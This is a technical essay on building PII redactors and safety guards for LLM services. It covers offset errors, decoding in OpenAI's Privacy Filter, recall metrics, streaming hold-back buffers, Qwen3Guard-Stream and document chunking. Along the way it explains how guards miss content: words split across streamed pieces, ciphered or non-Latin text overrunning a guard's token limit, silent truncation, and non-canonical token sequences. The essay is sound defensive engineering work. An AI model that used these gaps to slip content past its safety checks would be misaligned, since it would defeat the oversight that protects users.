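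Replacing from right to left works only if the original positions are correct and the spans do not overlap. If they overlap, the first replacement changes text that the second still refers to. Presidio resolves most overlaps by keeping the larger span, but when two spans only partly overlap, it replaces each one, so "George Washington Square Park" can become `<PERSON><LOCATION>`. Developers who write their own masking code can merge overlapping spans before replacing anything.

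The program can also work from left to right without changing the original. It copies the text before the first span into a new string, adds the placeholder, copies the text between the first and second spans, and continues this way to the end. The positions stay valid because they refer to the original. The program can also record where it puts each placeholder in the new string, which produces a position map for the masked text.

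### Comparing the slice with the reported text

Many detectors, including Azure's and those in Alauda's documentation, return the words they found as well as their position. Before masking, a program can extract the text at the reported position and compare it with the reported words. In the thumbs-up example, a detector that counted clusters would report "555-0134" at 14–22, but a program that counted code points would find " 555-013" there. Every row of the mismatch table fails this comparison, and so does the ﷺ example, where the extracted text is empty.

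The reported text must come from the detector. In the FMS bug, the orchestrator's response listed the email address as "they are stup", which was the text at the wrong position. One of the developers noted that the program was slicing the message again to fill in this field. Comparing the field with the same slice would always have succeeded. If the detector normalizes its input, the reported text may contain ordinary letters where the original has full-width ones, but the program can normalize the slice in the same way before comparing them.

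Amazon Comprehend's findings contain a type, a score and two offsets, but no text. A program can still check whether the text between the offsets plausibly matches the type. For example, an email address should contain an @, so "they are stup" would fail the check. This check catches large shifts more reliably than small ones, because a phone number with one digit missing still looks much like a phone number.

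When the comparison fails, searching the message for the reported words can lead to masking the wrong text. In "Analysis for Ana", the first match for "Ana" is inside "Analysis", so masking only that match would leave the name visible. Masking every match would hide the name but also damage "Analysis", which may be acceptable in a log. When the message is a request on its way to the main model, stopping with an error is usually better, because a failed comparison makes every other position from the same detector suspect too.

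## Converting token labels into redacted characters

Many redactors use a model that labels tokens, so they have to convert the labels into character positions before masking the text. A mistake in that conversion puts the mask in the wrong place even if all the later programs count in the same unit. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model released in April 2026, is a good example because the company published its labels, its decoding method and samples of its output.

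### From scores to labels

Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of private data, including names, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the model gives every token 33 scores. One is for background text, and each of the other 32 is for one of the eight categories paired with one of four labels: beginning (B), inside (I), end (E) or single (S), which marks an item that is only one token long.

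Choosing the best label for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence of labels. Suppose "Ana Silva called" is three tokens and the model assigns these probabilities, with all four labels referring to a person's name.

| Token | B | I | E | S | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Silva | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| called | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

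If the most probable labels are S (a single-token item) for "Ana", E (the end of an item) for "Silva" and background for the next token, the sequence is invalid because no label marks the beginning of the item that E ends. A program that ignores the stray E would mask "Ana" and leave "Silva" visible.

Privacy Filter uses constrained Viterbi decoding, which chooses the best sequence as a whole. After B or I, the next label must be I or E in the same category. After E, S or background, it must be B, S or background. Among the permitted sequences, the decoder finds the labels y₁ to y_T with the highest total

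start(y₁) + Σ score(y_t) + Σ transition(y_{t−1}, y_t) + end(y_T).

If the start, transition and end terms are all zero and the scores are log probabilities, adding the scores is the same as multiplying the probabilities in the table. B, E, background gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, while S, background, background gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The decoder picks the first, so the whole name is masked. At each token it keeps only the best sequence ending in each label, which saves it from trying every one. Developers can adjust six transition settings to make spans start more easily and run longer, which hides more private data but also more ordinary words.

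Software that runs the same model may leave this step out. Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, returns the raw scores and leaves the decoding to the caller. Replicate's *cog-openai-privacy-filter* describes a version without the Viterbi decoder. Its developer made this version after the official package failed to start on Replicate. This version merges neighbouring spans that have the same label, which repairs a name that the model split in two, but not a name with an unlabelled token in the middle.

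In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) use a detector that joins consecutive tokens scoring above a threshold. A second classifier predicts which kinds of data the message contains. This removes many false alarms, so they can lower the token threshold and recover more of each item.

### From tokens to characters

An offset map records which characters each token came from. The table shows one possible tokenization of "Call Ana Silva at 555-0134".

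| Token | Characters | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Call" | 0–4 | Background |
| " Ana" | 4–8 | Person, B |
| " Sil" | 8–12 | Person, I |
| "va" | 12–14 | Person, E |
| " at" | 14–17 | Background |
| " " | 17–18 | Background |
| "555" | 18–21 | Phone, B |
| "-" | 21–22 | Phone, I |
| "013" | 22–25 | Phone, I |
| "4" | 25–26 | Phone, E |

A span runs from the start of its first token to the end of its last, which gives 4–14 for the name and 18–26 for the number. The name itself starts at 5, but its first token includes the space before it. Masking the space leaks nothing, though it joins the placeholder to "Call". Replicate's version trims spaces from both ends of each span. The program has to check that a character is a space before trimming it. Adding one to every start position would work for this message, but it would leave the "A" visible in "Ana called".

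Some software returns no character positions. Software Mansion's mobile version of Privacy Filter reports each item's decoded text and token numbers. In the table, the name covers tokens 1 up to but not including 4. A developer who mistook these numbers for character positions would mask "all" in "Call".

A token can also straddle the edge of a name. Suppose a tokenizer splits "reportAna.pdf" into "rep", "ortA", "na" and ".pdf". The second token can have only one label. If the model labels it as background, the result is "reportA\*\*.pdf", and if the model labels it as part of a name, the result is "rep\*\*\*\*\*\*.pdf". No choice of labels masks exactly "Ana". Hiding three extra letters is usually better than exposing part of the name, but the model has to learn to do this. If the developers label a token as part of a name only when it lies entirely inside the name, they train the model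 to leave the "A" visible.

Preparing that training data requires the opposite conversion, from characters to tokens. The forum question *Best way to get the closest token indices of input of char_to_token* describes a lookup function that returns nothing when an annotated span starts or ends on a space. The programmer instead looks up every character in the span and takes the lowest and highest token numbers. Code that skipped the failed lookups would lose the label and teach the model to treat an annotated name as ordinary text.

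With a byte-level tokenizer, a token may hold only part of a character. If the model labels only some of a character's tokens, the masking code should widen the span to the whole character. It should also take positions from the offset map rather than from the lengths of separately decoded tokens, since each fragment can decode to a replacement symbol and shift all later positions.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found no consistent link between the number of tokens per word and how well the filter detected person names in encyclopedic text. Hindi took 1.94 tokens per word and had an F1 score of 0.268, while Persian took 1.65 and scored 0.038. Names that break into many tokens offer more chances to miss a piece, which might explain why detectors do worse in some scripts, but Uppala considers gaps in the training data a more likely cause. The low scores may also reflect the texts,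 since Privacy Filter is meant to find private individuals and encyclopedias mostly cover public ones.

### An end position beyond the end of the text

One sample in OpenAI's model card uses the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." The output places the name at 0–10 and the address at 20–31. The address is ten characters long, including the full stop, so it should end at 30, where the sentence itself ends. Every character is ASCII, so the choice of text unit does not affect these positions. The August edition of the card, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), still gives 31.

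This may be a typing error in the card and not a fault in the software. In a real system, the error would be easy to miss at the end of a message, because Python ignores the part of a slice that runs past the end of the string, so the result would match the reported text. In the middle of a message, it would mask one character too many. Comparing the length of the span with that of the reported text catches the error in both cases. Here the span is 31 − 20 = 11 characters long, but the address has ten.

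The card is also inconsistent about the full stop. The detailed output includes it in the address, so the redacted sentence ends without one. In another output for the same sentence, the full stop comes after the placeholder.

Replicate's sample output contains a more harmful error. An email address ends at position 56, and the 16 characters ". My API key is " follow it, so the key "sk-abc123" starts at 72, but the sample lists it at 73–82. A program that masked those positions would leave the "s" visible and hide the full stop after the key. The sample's redacted text is still correct. Comparing the slice at the listed positions with the reported text would reveal this error.

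Privacy Filter's output also has a `decoded_mismatch` field, which is false in the card's example. OpenAI does not define it there, but the name suggests that it is true when the decoded tokens differ from the original text. If so, masking code should stop when the value is true, because the positions may belong to a different string.

OpenAI warns in the card of "fragmented or shifted span boundaries" in long documents, mixed formats and text with heavy punctuation. In one example, line breaks split the URL of a LinkedIn profile, and the model labels two pieces of it as names instead of labeling the entire URL as a private link. The model found 63.1% of the private data that had unusual spacing.

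### Positions stated by a language model

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to list the private data in a message with start and end positions, but this works badly. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) explain in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that a model has no direct access to character positions and learns only indirectly how many characters each token contains. To locate a name late in a message, it would have to add up the lengths of all the earlier tokens. They call the resulting positions "informed guesses".

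In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to find names and other entities, and measured their accuracy with several output formats. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. In the nested datasets, one entity can lie inside another.

| Output format | Separate entities | Nested entities |
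|---|---|---|
| Copy of the text with brackets around entities | 91.91 | 82.85 |
| Quoted entity and which occurrence it is | 91.17 | 80.07 |
| Quoted entity with start and end positions | 53.91 | 34.53 |

Even after training on examples with correct positions, the models could not state them reliably.

Semin and colleagues tested larger models without fine-tuning and gave partial credit for overlapping characters. On names in 13 languages, Llama-3.3-70B scored 27.7 when it stated character positions and 82.8 when it put tags in a copy of the text. Writing the character position before each input word raised the position score to 70.0. Letting a model reason first sometimes helped too, because it could number the characters one by one, but some answers then ran out of space. Newer and larger models may count better.

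OpenAI labeled part of Privacy Filter's training data by having a GPT-5 family model annotate text in both formats, explicit positions and tags, using medium and high reasoning for each. A disagreement between the formats could expose a miscounted position, but OpenAI does not explain in the card how it combined the results.

### Finding the quoted text

The usual alternative is to have the model return the private words and an ordinary program find them in the message. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for private-data detectors, used this method with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because stated positions were "not always reliable". The search program can report each word's position in whatever unit the masking code needs.

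The search fails if the model does not copy the words exactly. For example, Llama-3.3-70B returned "Saint-Gaudens" when the text had "Saint - Gaudens". A failed search leaves the name unmasked, so a redactor has to treat it as an error, not as an empty result.

LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans* describes a library that tries looser matches when the exact search fails. The library labels each result with the type of match. One type covers only the opening words of the quotation, which may be enough to highlight a passage for a reader but could leave a surname visible in redacted text.

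Semin and colleagues prevent copying errors with LogitMatch, which restricts the model's quotations to text that occurs in the input. It allows any token that continues the original text, rather than requiring the same tokens, because the model may split a word differently from the input. LogitMatch raised a 24-billion-parameter model's score for finding grammatical errors from 15.5 to 23.0, but lowered Llama's score on names from 81.7 to 79.8.

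Exact copying does not identify which occurrence to mask when the same words appear twice. In "The May invoice is for May", a model can correctly report that "May" is a person. A program that masks the first match produces "The \*\*\* invoice is for May", which hides the month and shows the name. Masking every match would hide the name but also the month. If both mentions were the person and the model listed the name only once, masking the first match would leave the second visible.

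The model can instead state which occurrence it means. Semin and colleagues tested this on sequences of random words in which only some occurrences of a pattern qualified, and Llama's score rose from 48.5 to 86.5. The model still has to count, but only to a small number. The model and the masking program must also start counting from the same number. The format used by Zhan, Wang and Huang numbers the first occurrence 1, while an example from Semin and colleagues numbers it 0. If the model counts from 0 and the program from 1, the program masks the wrong "May".

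LangExtract matches repeated quotations to successive occurrences in the text instead of asking the model for a number, so the second "Ahab" in the model's list corresponds to the second "Ahab" in the text. This works when the model lists every mention. In the invoice example, the model should list only one "May", but the library would match it to the earliest occurrence, which is the month.

Tagging a full copy of the text handles repetition without any counting, and Semin and colleagues found it the most consistent method overall. A program can remove the tags and check that the result matches the original. If it does, the tags show exactly where each item is, and the program can mask the original at those positions. However, the model has to write out the entire message.

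### What a recall score counts

A redactor can have high recall and still leave people identifiable. Consider this message:

"Ana Quill, born 07/08/2001, card 4111 1111 1111 1111, phone 555-0134."

It contains four private items. Suppose the tokenizer keeps "Ana" and " Quill" whole and splits digits into groups of up to three. The name then takes 2 tokens, the date 6, the card number 11 and the phone number 4, for a total of 23. If the redactor misses only " Quill", the log reads:

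"\*\*\* Quill, born \*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*, card \*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*, phone \*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*."

Anyone at the company who knows a customer called Quill can probably tell who this is. The table compares that result with a harmless error, in which the redactor hides all four items and the punctuation mark after each.

| Measure of recall | Surname left visible | Punctuation also masked |
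|---|---|---|
| Tokens masked | 22 of 23 (96%) | 100% |
| Characters masked | 40 of 46 (87%) | 100% |
| Items at least partly masked | 4 of 4 (100%) | 100% |
| Items with exactly the right boundaries | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0% |
| Items completely masked | 3 of 4 (75%) | 100% |

Token recall gives the 19-character card number more than five times the weight of the name. If every message in a log had this form and this error, token recall would still be 96% even though every customer's surname was visible. Exact matching gives the harmless error a far lower score than the leak. Counting completely masked items avoids both problems. It treats the leak as one missed item out of four, however short the name is, and ignores the extra punctuation.

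Token recall also depends on the tokenizer. If " Quill" took three tokens, the same leak would lower the score to 22 of 25, or 88%. Counting characters allows a fairer comparison between models. Semin and colleagues define character recall as |C_p ∩ C_g| / |C_g|, where C_p is the set of positions the model marked and C_g is the set it should have marked. This measure still gives long numbers more weight than short names.

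OpenAI reports both token and exact-span scores for Privacy Filter. On CredData, a collection of code containing passwords and keys, the model found 96.5% of the secret tokens. Its F1 score was 0.842 for tokens but only 0.617 for exact spans, which OpenAI links to wrong boundaries on partly detected secrets. Some of those spans may have been too long, which is harmless, and others too short. On PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of personal data, the F1 score was 0.960 for tokens, the 96% cited in OpenAI's announcement, and 0.926 for exact spans.

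The gap can be much larger. Vats and colleagues tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages and calculated F1 scores under two rules.

| Detector | Any overlap counts | Exact boundaries required |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 |

Privacy Filter lost two-thirds of its score under the exact rule and fell behind GLiNER, a model that finds any entity types the user names. The drop does not show how much data Privacy Filter exposed, because the scores count harmless boundary mismatches and real leaks alike as errors. The benchmark marks the first name and surname in a full name separately, whereas Privacy Filter gives each token one label and tends to return the full name as one span. Spans with untrimmed leading spaces would also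 fail the exact rule without leaking anything.

The looser rule counts any overlap as a success, so it errs in the other direction and can overstate how well the text would be redacted. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of detectors' robustness, uses this rule and acknowledges that it gives an "optimistic upper bound".

Comparisons are also unreliable when different models are scored by different rules. Uppala reports that XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, overtook Privacy Filter after fine-tuning on about 500 examples, with an F1 score of 0.888 against 0.855. But Uppala required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter and accepted any overlap from the XLM-RoBERTa baseline. If the same difference in rules applied to the fine-tuned versions, some of that lead may come from the scoring.

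A redactor that completely masks most private items can still leave a leak in many documents. The records in REDACT contain about 24 private items each. If a redactor completely masked 95% of items and its errors were independent, only 29% of such records (0.95²⁴) would have every private item completely masked. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would probably be higher. A team can measure it directly by counting the documents with no private text left visible.

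## Checking text in pieces: streams, chunks and length limits

A redactor that masks names correctly can still miss one if the name reaches it in two parts. Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each piece to the user as the model generates it, and many systems split long documents to fit a guard's length limit. A check that works on the complete text may fail on the pieces, even if every program counts in the same text unit.

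### Which conversions survive cutting

Joining tokens into bytes gives the same result piece by piece as all at once, but splitting text into tokens may not. Firestone and colleagues prove that reading bytes as UTF-8 characters may not either. If u stands for that reading, then for some byte sequences p and q,

u(pq) ≠ u(p)u(q).

A program can therefore join tokens into bytes as they arrive, but it can't always turn those bytes into characters straight away.

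Decoding each token separately can destroy a character that is split between tokens. For example, OpenAI's tokenizer cuts the Devanagari letter अ after the second of its three bytes. Neither piece is valid UTF-8 by itself, so a decoder normally replaces each with the replacement character, � (U+FFFD). The user sees two of these symbols, and a filter that searches the decoded text for a word containing अ finds nothing. Later programs can't recover the letter from the decoded text, because every invalid sequence becomes the same symbol.

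### Garbled characters in serving engines

In 2023 a user of Hugging Face's TGI, a program for serving language models, reported missing and garbled characters in streamed text. The serving programs vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang had similar bugs with the same cause, and all three adopted TGI's fix.

The fix is to keep the token IDs and decode the most recent ones again whenever a new token arrives. If the decoded text has grown and does not end in �, the program sends the new characters. Otherwise it waits. The table shows this process for the first six tokens of the *Rigveda*.

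| Bytes in the new token | Decoded text ends in | Characters sent |
|---|---|---|
| E0 A4 | � | None |
| 85 | अ | अ |
| E0 A4 | � | None |
| 97 | ग | ग |
| E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | � | None |
| A8 | न | ् and न |

The fifth token contains one complete mark and two of the next letter's three bytes, so the program waits for the third byte and then sends the mark and the letter together. Hugging Face's *Decoders* describes a class, DecodeStream, that handles characters split this way.

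The method works only if a single program decodes the whole stream. If one program decodes the first five tokens of this word and another decodes the remaining seven, the joined text is missing न, the "n" in the name of the god Agni.

Some programs drop invalid bytes instead of replacing them. The Unicode standard strongly discourages this, because joining the text on either side can create a new meaning. Suppose a filter checks for the word "lottery", and a stray byte separates "lot" from "tery". If the filter replaces the byte with �, it finds no match, but a later program that drops the byte produces "lottery".

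Firestone and colleagues also found the problem in Synchromesh, another grammar tool, which had trouble with symbols such as ∀ because, like SynCode, it checked characters instead of bytes. An earlier version of the paper, *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*, reports that the theory predicted some of the bugs before the researchers found them.

A keyword filter can also search bytes. In valid UTF-8, the bytes of one character never occur inside another, so a search for a listed word's bytes cannot find a match starting in the middle of a character. The filter still needs whole characters to normalize text or ignore case.

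### A word split between two pieces

A filter that searches each piece separately can miss text that is split across pieces, even if every piece is decoded correctly. A filter that blocks the word "lottery" will not find it if it arrives as "Lot" and "tery". An email address can likewise be split into "ana@exam" and "ple.com", and a masking placeholder into `<PER` and `SON>`.

LiteLLM, the gateway that replaces private data with placeholders, had to handle placeholders split across events when restoring names in streamed replies. In *fix(presidio): handle Anthropic native SSE bytes in streaming unmask hook*, firestaerter3 proposed collecting the entire reply first, so users would receive it all at once. A later proposal instead carried an unfinished placeholder over to the next event.

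An automated review of the first proposal found a more serious gap affecting LiteLLM's separate option for masking private data in replies. The proposed code would have let streams in Anthropic's own format through unmasked, with only a warning in the log. A redactor that cannot process a stream should stop it, since a warning does not keep the data from the user.

### Holding back the last few characters

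A filter can catch split words without collecting the entire reply. If the longest listed word has L characters, it only has to hold back the last L − 1:

1. Add the new piece to the text held back earlier.
2. Search the combined text.
3. If it contains a listed word, stop the reply or mask the word.
4. Otherwise, release everything except the last L − 1 characters.
5. When the reply ends, search the remaining text and release it if it is clean.

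This works because an incomplete word is missing at least one character, so at most L − 1 of its characters have arrived, all at the end of the text.

Suppose the longest word on the list is "lottery", so L is 7 and the filter holds back six characters. The reply "You won the lottery" arrives in three pieces.

| New piece | Text searched | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You won" | "You won" | "Y" | "ou won" |
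| " the lot" | "ou won the lot" | "ou won t" | "he lot" |
| "tery" | "he lottery" | Nothing, because the search finds a match | "he lottery" |

The user has seen "You won t" when the filter stops the reply. A delay of six characters is little more than one token, at the 4.8 characters per token that Zychlinski and Kainan measured for one English passage. Longer patterns need a longer delay. An email address can have up to 254 characters, so a filter that catches every possible address has to hold back 253 characters, or about 53 tokens. A model that generates 50 tokens a second would take about a second to generate that many.

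vLLM uses this kind of buffer for stop strings, which are strings chosen by a developer to end a reply. When the developer wants the stop string left out of the reply, vLLM holds back one character less than the length of the longest one and releases the rest when generation finishes. Each search goes back just far enough to catch a match that began in earlier text, so vLLM does not search the whole reply again.

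Another part of vLLM, which parses structured output, holds back text only while it could still become a listed string. In the same example, it would release "You won" immediately, because that text doesn't end with the start of "lottery". After the second piece, it would hold back only "lot". Most ordinary text would pass with almost no delay, so this is the better choice for a list of fixed words.

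Either buffer can fail if the filter measures L incorrectly. The Hindi word कुल ("total") has three code points and nine bytes. A program that measures L in code points but holds back L − 1 bytes keeps only two bytes, so it releases the first letter before the last one arrives. Counting in tokens is also unsafe, because a model can write "lottery" as one token or as seven single-letter tokens.

The filter should also measure L after any cleaning. A zero-width space inside "lottery" makes the word eight code points long, so a buffer of six raw code points can release the "l" before the final "y" arrives. As with assembled prompts, the filter has to normalize the joined text.

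Some searches need context around the match. A filter that blocks "lot" only as a whole word needs the next character before it can decide, because "tery" might follow. It also needs the last character it released, to check whether "lot" starts a new word. A redactor that masks email addresses should wait until the address has clearly ended. "Ana@example.co" is already a plausible address, but masking it immediately may leave the "m" of ".com" visible.

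### Patterns with no maximum length

Some patterns have no natural L. A web address can be very long, and a pattern that allows any number of spaces between the digits of a card number can match text of any length. For these patterns, the filter can hold back text from the point where a match might have begun until the pattern completes or fails. It also needs a cap on how much text it holds, because otherwise one unfinished pattern could hold up the rest of the reply. When the held text reaches the cap, the filter should mask it or stop the reply, since releasing it would let long matches through.

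If the aim is only to alert a reviewer, the filter can release text immediately and keep a record of how much of the pattern it has matched. The alert will be correct, but the user will already have seen most of the match.

Harmful meaning has no maximum length either, and searching for fixed words often can't find it. A guard classifier can look for it, but most guards expect a complete text. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that a service can either hold the reply until the guard has finished or show it immediately and risk exposing the user to unsafe text.

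### Guards that label each token

A service can run an ordinary guard repeatedly during a reply, but the repeated checks add up to a lot of compute. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by giving a guard the whole reply so far after every 32 tokens. For a reply of 1,024 tokens, the guard would read 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens if it reread the reply from the beginning each time.

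Their alternative, Qwen3Guard-Stream, keeps its internal state and reads each token once. It labels every token safe, controversial or unsafe as the main model generates it. To train it, the researchers had to find the token where each unsafe reply became unsafe. They cut replies after each token and had several models continue them. They marked a token as the start of the unsafe part if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text up to that token to be already unsafe.

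The streaming guard scored about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete replies. In about 86% of 813 unsafe replies, the first token it flagged fell within the sentence human annotators marked. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the guard detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of them.

Labelling every token creates many chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged one token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token replies. To reduce false alarms, Qwen3Guard-Stream acts only after two consecutive tokens are labelled unsafe or controversial. Real errors probably cluster, so this rule prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. Published scores also depend on the rule for triggering a guard. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses each streaming guard's default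 trigger and counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point.

Per-token labels keep unsafe text off the screen only if the service also holds some text back. Zhao and colleagues combined their guard with CARE, a system that keeps a buffer of 40 tokens, deletes text when the guard detects harm and has the model try again. The share of safe replies from Qwen3-4B without reasoning rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. Unlike the L − 1 rule, a 40-token buffer can't guarantee that unsafe text is held back, because the guard may need more than 40 tokens to recognise the harm.

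Other designs differ in how much text they need before deciding. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that reached at least 95% of the performance of full-reply guards after reading the first 18% of a reply on average. *SentGuard* (2026) checks sentence by sentence and uses a waiting buffer. It stopped unsafe replies early, which saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

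### Streaming between two tokenizers

Qwen3Guard-Stream receives token IDs, so it works best with a main model that shares Qwen3's tokenizer. A service whose main model uses a different tokenizer cannot pass the IDs directly to the guard, because the same ID stands for different text in another vocabulary. Qwen instructs developers to tokenize the text again with Qwen3's vocabulary and feed it to the guard incrementally.

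Checking streamed text is difficult because the guard's tokenizer may split a word differently when it arrives in pieces. Suppose the main model generates "lot" and then "tery", while the guard's tokenizer has a single token for "lottery". If the service immediately gives the guard the token for "lot", it cannot replace that token when the rest arrives. The guard then receives a non-canonical token sequence. Geh and colleagues found that such sequences can make a guard miss more harmful text.

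The service can avoid this by waiting for a point that later text cannot change. Many BPE tokenizers first divide text at spaces and punctuation and never merge across those divisions, so the service can hold back the unfinished word and send the rest. Chinese has no spaces between words, so such points are further apart and the delay is longer. The service also has to assemble complete characters before tokenizing, since the main model's tokens may end partway through a character.

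Batching adds more delay. Qwen's example for SGLang sends the guard eight tokens at a time, so the guard cannot label the first token of a batch until the main model has generated the eighth. A service that displays tokens immediately would show all eight before the guard had labeled any of them.

Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard to reduce the dependence on one tokenizer. Training labels for guards such as Qwen3Guard-Stream mark the exact token where a reply becomes unsafe, and that position has no direct equivalent in another vocabulary. StreamGuard instead learns to forecast how harmful the finished reply will be:

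V(x, y≤t) = E[harm of the finished reply | prompt x, first t tokens of the reply].

To estimate V, the researchers had four models write four continuations each and averaged the harm scores of the resulting replies. The scores are assigned to pieces of text, so the researchers could reuse them to train guards with other tokenizers.

The comparison used the same 813 unsafe replies for every guard. A guard was "on time" if it triggered by the end of the sentence that human annotators had marked.

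| Guard | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

A StreamGuard trained on the transferred scores and based on a Gemma model with only a billion parameters missed 3.5%, so moving the training data to another tokenizer did little harm, if any.

To compare guards that use different tokenizers, Kavumba and colleagues decoded the replies one Qwen token at a time and gave every guard the text so far, skipping any step that ended partway through a character. They note that this slightly disadvantages guards that don't use Qwen's tokenizer.

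The test is also easier for a guard than a long conversation would be. The marked sentence was the first in 91% of the replies, so the results show little about harm that appears after several harmless paragraphs. A guard could count as on time even if the user had read most of an unsafe sentence before the guard stopped it.

### Limits in characters and limits in tokens

Long inputs cause a similar problem before the main model writes anything. Suppose a web form accepts 2,000 characters and a guard reads at most 512 tokens. Ordinary English averages 4.8 characters per token, so a full message takes about 420 tokens and fits. Zychlinski and Kainan's passage averaged 2.1 characters per token after a simple cipher. At that rate, a message of the same length would take about 960 tokens, and the guard could read only about half of it.

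Text in other scripts can exceed the limit without any encoding. In the same study, a three-character Chinese greeting took six GPT-2 tokens. At that rate, 512 tokens would cover 256 characters, about an eighth of the message. A developer who tested the form only in English would never reach the guard's limit.

If the software silently cuts a message to fit the guard's length limit, the guard returns an ordinary verdict on the part it received. The main model usually has a much higher limit, so it processes the rest unchecked. The guard's response should therefore include how much text it processed, and the service should treat the message as unchecked if the guard didn't process all of it.

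Byte limits also depend on how the text is encoded. Some Presidio deployments cap requests at 1 MB, for example. By default, LiteLLM splits any text that would produce a request larger than 500,000 bytes, and it measures the size after converting the text to JSON, the format in which it is sent. JSON software often writes é as `\u00e9`, which takes six bytes instead of the two it takes in UTF-8. A text of 200,000 such letters would grow from 400,000 bytes to 1.2 million, so a program that measured the original text would send a request over the cap.

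### Chunks and overlap

Chromium's *recorder*, a change to a deployed recorder app in the open-source browser project, splits content into chunks and runs a safety check on each one separately. Before the change, the app's safety model ran out of memory on inputs above about 8,000 tokens. Checking 11,000 tokens in chunks takes about two seconds. The change's description mentions no overlap between chunks.

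When chunks don't overlap, a boundary can cut a harmful passage in two. If a passage of ℓ tokens starts at a random position in a long text, chunks of C tokens cut it with probability (ℓ − 1)/C. With 2,000-token chunks, that probability is about 10% for a 200-token passage but only 0.05% for a two-token name, so a test that places such names at random would almost never reveal the problem.

Repeating the last L − 1 tokens of each chunk at the start of the next ensures that every passage of up to L tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. For a text of n tokens and an overlap of o, the number of chunks is

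⌈(n − o)/(C − o)⌉.

Splitting an 11,000-token text into chunks of 2,000 tokens with an overlap of 200 gives six chunks, the same number as without overlap. The overlap removes most of these failures, and the model reads only 12,000 tokens instead of 11,000.

A redactor also has to combine the results. It may find "Ana Sil" at the end of one chunk and "Ana Silva" in the next, so it should mask all the original text that either span covers.

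More chunks also mean more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag 5.9% of harmless six-chunk documents. A developer who sets the alarm threshold on short messages has to measure the false alarm rate again on whole documents.

Some systems leave the choice of chunks to the developer. *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes an optional service that splits long inputs to help them fit token limits. Its sample configuration uses `whole_doc_chunker`, which, judging by its name, keeps the document in one piece. That preserves context, but the detector's own limit still applies, so anyone who copies the sample should test it with a document that exceeds that limit.

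### Meaning spread across chunks

A fixed overlap between chunks doesn't help when the meaning depends on passages too far apart to fall in the same chunk. Suppose the first page of a document reads, "Below, 'the office' means Ana's home", and the ninth reads, "The office is at 12 3rd St." Together the sentences reveal Ana's home address, but a guard that checks each page separately finds only a definition and what looks like a business address.

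Missing context can also cause false alarms. A threat in the middle of a novel looks more serious without the chapter that introduces the character who makes it.

A guard that keeps its state from one piece to the next, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, can use earlier text until it reaches its context limit. It cannot use text that has not arrived, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may be less reliable on ambiguous phrases early in a reply. A developer can also give each chunk a short summary of the preceding ones, but the summary may leave out a definition needed to understand the chunk.

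For uploaded documents, the service should check the main model's reply as well as the chunks. The main model may have read all nine pages together. If its reply gives "12 3rd St" as Ana's home address, the private information is together again in one sentence, which a redactor can recognise.

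## Designing and testing a pipeline whose parts agree

Most of the failures described so far happen because a filter or redactor checks one version of a message and a different version reaches the model or the log. A developer can prevent many of them by keeping a single version. A gateway decodes and normalizes each message once and passes the result to every other component, and no component changes the text after the check.

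### One version of the text

The gateway decodes the incoming bytes, parses the request, deletes any invisible characters that the service does not allow, and then applies NFC. Deletion comes before NFC because it can leave a letter next to a combining accent. NFC suits this step better than NFKC, which damages more text.

The check for broken characters has to run after parsing. JSON lets a sender write half of a surrogate pair as an ASCII escape code, so a request can be valid UTF-8 and still produce half a character when the gateway parses it. In the copy of tiktoken's source hosted by GeneNetwork, tiktoken repairs such text without a warning before encoding it. It joins the two halves of an emoji if a Python string holds them as separate items, and replaces a half that has no partner with �. A Python filter that runs before tiktoken therefore searches the two halves, while the model receives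 the emoji. The gateway should reject or repair such strings before any other check runs.

Some tokenizers normalize text too. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) explains that Qwen3's tokenizer converts text to NFC, while tiktoken applies no normalization. A filter placed before Qwen3 can therefore check a different sequence of code points from the one the model receives, unless the gateway has already applied NFC.

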